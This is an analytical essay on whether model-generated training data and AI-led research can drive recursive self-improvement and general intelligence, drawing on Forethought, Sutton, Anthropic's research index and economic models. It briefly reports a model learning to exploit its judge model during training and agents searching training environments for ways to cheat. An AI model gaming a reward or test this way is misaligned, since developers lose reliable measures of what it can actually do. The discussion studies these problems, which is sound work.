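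Models also check tests and training environments for flaws, which is skilled work that a human tester would otherwise do. Xiaomi has an agent attempt each programming task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and independently judges which ones solved the problem. The tests may be too strict if they fail an attempt that looks correct, or too lax if they pass one that looks wrong. Another agent searches the environments for ways to cheat, and it found many that Xiaomi's staff had not seen during training.

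People remain at the top of the chain of judges, but they now make fewer and more important judgements. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human ratings of its model's conversation on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people comparing each pair of answers. It used the ratings to adjust two judge models, one for testing and one for training. The testing judge came to agree with the human ratings more than the raters agreed with one another. It predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model 56.5% of the time, compared with a measured figure of 56.3%.

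Even a judge that accurate doesn't replace the raters, because their preferences can change. Reflection found that people's preferences shifted as the model improved. Raters cared most about whether weak answers covered the whole question, but cared more about whether stronger answers kept to the point. A judge fitted to the first set of ratings would have kept rewarding longer coverage after people had stopped wanting it, much as Yi and colleagues' student ends up at an outdated $\theta_c$.

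Reflection's first attempt at this training improved the model's conversation for a while and then ruined it, because the model had learned to exploit the judge. In the second attempt, improvement levelled off early. In the third, after Reflection fixed the loopholes, the model kept improving. This supports Reading 3 better than anything else in the pipeline, because the fixes were made between runs, from outside the training loop. It doesn't show that a person had to make them, because a capable enough model might have found the same loopholes, as Xiaomi's cheating agent did.

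### Choosing goals

Models already choose many small goals, such as which feature to remove from a program for another model to rebuild, or which mathematical concepts to combine in a problem. Reflection also ran an automated search for the instructions that made a judge model's ratings best match human ratings. In each case, someone had already decided what would count as success.

One of Reflection's rewards shows why data can't settle that decision. To discourage its model from guessing, the company gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 0.5. If admitting ignorance had earned 0.8, the model would have learned to answer only when it was at least 80% sure. A quiz player might prefer the 0.5 threshold, while a pharmacist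 might prefer 0.8. More training data could help the model estimate $p$, but the right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

People also change the goals when a system does something nobody had thought to forbid. After training on customer-service tasks, Reflection's model began to ask needless follow-up questions in other conversations. The company noticed, decided that this was a fault, and added two graders to penalise it and similar habits. DeepSeek collects employees' complaints for the same purpose on a larger scale. A model could probably learn to predict most such complaints, but it would learn from complaints that people had made.

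Needing people to specify the task is weak evidence about whether synthetic data can produce general intelligence, because even an assistant that could do any job would need to be told which one its employer wanted done. A system that couldn't work out what to learn next would be more seriously limited, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. They do select practice problems at the edge of their ability, but people chose the subjects in the pipelines above.

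### Whether curation is the source of progress

Some sceptics conclude that human curation drives the improvement. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) accepts that models generate data, rank outputs and write training code. He argues that this is assisted optimisation, because people still select the objectives and validate the data, and "the training loop is still externally defined".

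The experiments on verifiers give this argument some support. In both the news summary and handwritten digit experiments, a model that seemed to be learning from its own output was partly learning from human work through a filter. But Pickering also relies on model collapse, which mostly concerns unfiltered data, while the pipelines he describes filter heavily.

The argument also shows only that people are necessary, not that they are the source of what a model learns. When Reflection began training, its model could reliably solve about 10% of the competitive programming problems in the training set, and by the end it could solve about 70%. People had written many of the problems and tests, but they didn't show the model how to solve each problem during this stage. It found solutions by trying, which took a great deal of computation. It would have learned little without the tests and nothing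 from them without its own attempts, so crediting only one is arbitrary.

A common reply to sceptics is that human schooling is curated too. Adults choose the syllabus, write the textbooks, and set and mark the exercises, yet nobody concludes that the pupils lack general intelligence or that their abilities belong to the teachers. This is a good answer to the claim that curation by itself rules out general intelligence.

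Differences between human schooling and current synthetic data pipelines weaken the argument that these pipelines will produce general intelligence. A pupil learns algebra from perhaps a few thousand exercises and doesn't need a new grader for every later job. Most people also keep learning after they leave school, when they have to find their own problems and often learn of their mistakes only from the consequences.

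Humanity as a whole had no teacher, so people wrote the first textbooks themselves and corrected them over centuries by arguing with one another and testing ideas against the world. A closer comparison would therefore be between a society and a large group of models that maintain their own syllabus. Sceptics can point out that people discovered their mistakes when crops failed, bridges collapsed or medicines did not work. Models that run code or control laboratory equipment get some of the same correction, but so far mostly where people have set up the equipment and decided what to measure.

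## Whether models can produce the training data of their successors

Laboratories already use their current models to write tasks, grade answers and run experiments for the next ones. If models did all of this work, training could continue without new seeds, checks or goals from people, which would refute Reading 3. It might also speed up, because each model would be better than the last at building its successor. People usually call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and a shortage of suitable data is one of the main reasons to doubt that it would get far.

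The most thorough reply to that doubt is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It considers a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant. Forethought puts the start at the point where a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects those systems to be faster and more numerous than people, but still much worse at learning from little data. Current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

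### Data better than the best human work

Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best training data that a developer could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. So far, developers have moved their data closer to this ceiling by filtering out poor web pages, paying specialists to demonstrate their work, and turning existing software into tasks for a model to reproduce. These methods all rely on what people can already do, so they stop helping once a model is better than those people.

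Beyond that point, better data has to be built from scratch. A model can spend a long time on a problem and then train its successor to reach the answer faster. It can also write tasks that it can check but not yet solve, since checking is often easier. Human experts already write some RL environments of this kind, so Forethought expects data quality to keep improving past the ceiling. It also expects each improvement to require more resources, partly because long attempts at hard problems use scarce computing power.

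Nobody knows how much progress will slow once models need better data than the best human specialists can produce. Forethought points out that data in many areas is already close to that ceiling, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But steady progress there wouldn't show what happens past the ceiling, because a laboratory near it can still pay the best specialists in the field for data.

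### New techniques without textbooks

The second difficulty concerns knowledge of AI research. Models understand the transformer because their training text contains the paper that introduced it and millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If a model invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The model's successor could then be worse at research with the new technique than with the old one, even if the new technique is better. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

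Adding a model's write-up of its own invention to the training data wouldn't help much, since a model that needs many examples learns little from a few papers. The model could write the missing tutorials and programs, but at first it may not understand its invention well enough. Forethought compares this to general relativity, which people now understand far better than Einstein did in 1917.

In the rephrasing experiments, training on rephrased texts helped much more with questions about those texts than with general questions on a subject, which suggests that a model-written corpus would help with some tasks more than others. Research with a new technique is probably more like the general questions, because it raises problems that the original papers didn't answer. A model could also consult the papers while it works. In the experiments, access to the texts helped more than training on rephrased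 versions for both kinds of question, and it requires no new corpus.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought concludes that both problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration, because they would slow every stage by the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

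The arithmetic is right, and the argument needs less than Forethought assumes. Let $T_n$ be the time that step $n$ would take with no data problem, and let $h_n$ be the factor by which the data problem lengthens it. The next step is shorter than the last if

$$\frac{h_{n+1}}{h_n} < \frac{T_n}{T_{n+1}}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 4, so the second step would still be quicker than the first if the handicap nearly quadrupled between them. But that ratio is only an illustration. If each step would otherwise be 10% shorter than the one before, a handicap that grew by an eighth each time would make each step longer than the last.

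The more general model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) leads to the same distinction between constant and growing handicaps. In this model, whether improvements compound depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the simplest version, higher baseline productivity speeds up research without changing whether improvements compound. A constant handicap amounts to lower productivity, so it wouldn't change this either, but a growing handicap would.

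Forethought expects a constant handicap because no step beyond the ceiling can draw on the supply of human data. It follows that this supply runs out only once, but not that making data from scratch is equally hard at every level.

Synthetic training data might become harder to judge as it moves further beyond human examples, because a verifier that learned its standards from human work has fewer relevant examples to judge it by. The student model inherits the verifier's mistakes. The data might also become harder to write. A model could explain its first new technique in terms of the transformer, which people have written about extensively, but it would have to explain its fifth in terms of four others covered mainly by model-written text.

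The handicap could also shrink, because a better learner needs fewer examples. Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear once models can master a technique that is missing from human text. It thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely than a gradual one, in which data quality gets harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. If the slowdown is gradual, it has already affected past progress and would end once models pass the ceiling.

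A bigger problem is that the forecast may be flawed even before Forethought applies the handicap. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate past gains in efficiency, and Forethought accepts that better data may account for a large fraction of them. Developers made those gains while they could still draw on human experts and human text. If research brings lower returns without these sources, forecasters were too optimistic in expecting each step to be shorter than the last.

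It is therefore plausible that models can produce their successors' training data where a computer can check the work, as when a model tries to make a training program run faster. This is much less certain for deciding which research questions are worth pursuing. Forethought says it would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. It also thinks that data problems might significantly delay the automation of AI research if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, and that a shortage of computing power could well prevent the explosion.

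### A learning method that needs less data

Forethought's other response to the sceptical claim is that AI researchers might discover, during the explosion, a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Progress would then not depend on ever-better synthetic data, because the resulting system could learn each new job from a small amount of real data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

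The argument relies on the premise that learning methods transfer to new tasks better than the networks they train, as AlphaZero's method did. Similarly, the transformer was designed for language but also works for images and sound. Forethought therefore expects a method that AI researchers develop on simulated tasks to work on real ones. It suggests developing the method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, and repeating this until the method transfers.

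If researchers could use simulated tasks to find a method that lets a system learn an unfamiliar job from a few demonstrations, the limits of synthetic data would matter much less. The system would pass the working test of generality even if no amount of synthetic data could have taught it that job directly. Synthetic data would still have contributed, because it helped researchers find the method. Sceptics could no longer reply, as they can with AlphaZero, that only the method is general, because the finished system would contain the method.

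It is much less clear that AI researchers would find such a method. Humans learn from few examples, so such learning is possible, but Forethought admits that nobody knows how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. AlphaZero's transfer between board games is also weak evidence of transfer to tasks that lack fixed rules or quick results.

Reed (2026) argues the opposite in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He says that most tasks have no record of how to do them, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Online text about business contains plenty of advice on raising money but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says a simulation can't supply the missing records, because customers and competitors reveal what they want only by responding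 to real offers.

He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good general learning method from one that merely did well on their tests. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. This is a problem for Forethought's plan, although the plan includes checks on some real tasks.

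Reed's argument is stronger against a system that never leaves the data centre than against one that acquires a good learning method there and then collects the missing records outside. Forethought proposes the latter for the period after the intelligence explosion, but acknowledges that companies might refuse to share their data. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually through use in the real economy, so Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about speed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reaches much the same conclusion about the wider debate.

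Making good tasks still depends heavily on experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for frontier labs, told Transformer that expertise is the main constraint. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. He said that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

### Learning from experience

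Other sceptics think developers should stop relying on prepared data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning. They want training data that improves as the agent does, and they expect any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data to fall behind the agent.

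On a podcast in August 2026, Sutton called the industry's turn to synthetic data "just a big mistake", according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*. "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," he said. He also dismissed physical simulators, calling the world "infinitely complex" and any imitation of it "microscopic" by comparison.

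These remarks follow from what Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need continual updating. The two have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way, so Sutton has a commercial interest in this approach as well as a long-held scientific view.

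Sutton's position supports a narrower claim than the sceptical one. AlphaZero's games were both synthetic data and the program's own experience, as are a model's attempts in RLVR. Silver and Sutton reject a data set, or a way of producing one, that stays the same while the learner improves. Their objection leaves open the possibility that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from what it generates, provided that it keeps getting feedback from the world.

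The remark about other people's minds is a stronger objection, because it concerns information that a model can't work out by reasoning. Reflection, for example, had to ask its raters again to find out that their preferences had changed. But an incomplete model of human behaviour can still be useful for practice, just as a physical simulator can teach a pilot or a robot a good deal while leaving out nearly everything about the world.

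Sutton's alternative requires agents that learn throughout their lives without losing what they already know, but today's neural networks often overwrite old knowledge with new. The Decoder reports that Sutton regards reliable continual learning as the main open requirement for his design. Forethought and Sutton are therefore both counting on a better learning method. Forethought thinks AI researchers could find one by working mostly on simulated tasks, while Sutton expects agents to need continual contact with the world.

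### How much research models now lead

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how far models have taken over AI research. Its index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work measured reached AL5. Anthropic plans to update the index regularly, but no newer figure seems to have appeared by late November.

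The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which examined internal messages and documents, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. It also measures Claude's share of the work, not the pace of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the effect could be larger. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

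Other signs of heavier use have the same limitation. Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That is a large change in how researchers work, but the chart measures only spending.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training hardware. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that improves algorithms. The condition is

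$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so their ratio is about 1. The other two terms are elasticities. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage change in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage change in research effort when capability rises by 1%.

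Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate from past data that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain has to at least double the research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. That is only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

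They stress that the estimate is very rough. The 9% is also an average, so if the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. But research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on engineers' productivity. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list data among the possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming.

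Very little of this evidence is about data. Anthropic's headline figure covers research as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the work Claude leads is making training data, or how good that data is. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues calibrate has no separate term for data. They found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data, although Transformer mentions guesses that generating it takes around 20% of computing power.

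Researchers also disagree about how much of the past progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose experiments to separate the two. A laboratory could train one model with old methods on new data and another with new methods on old data. To test the sceptical claim, it would also have to separate new data made by people from new data made by models without fresh human seeds or checks.

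Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to sustain the loop. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with most of the progress in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Reading 2 would then hold on a much larger scale, unless the narrow systems discovered a learning method that also worked in other fields, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible too.
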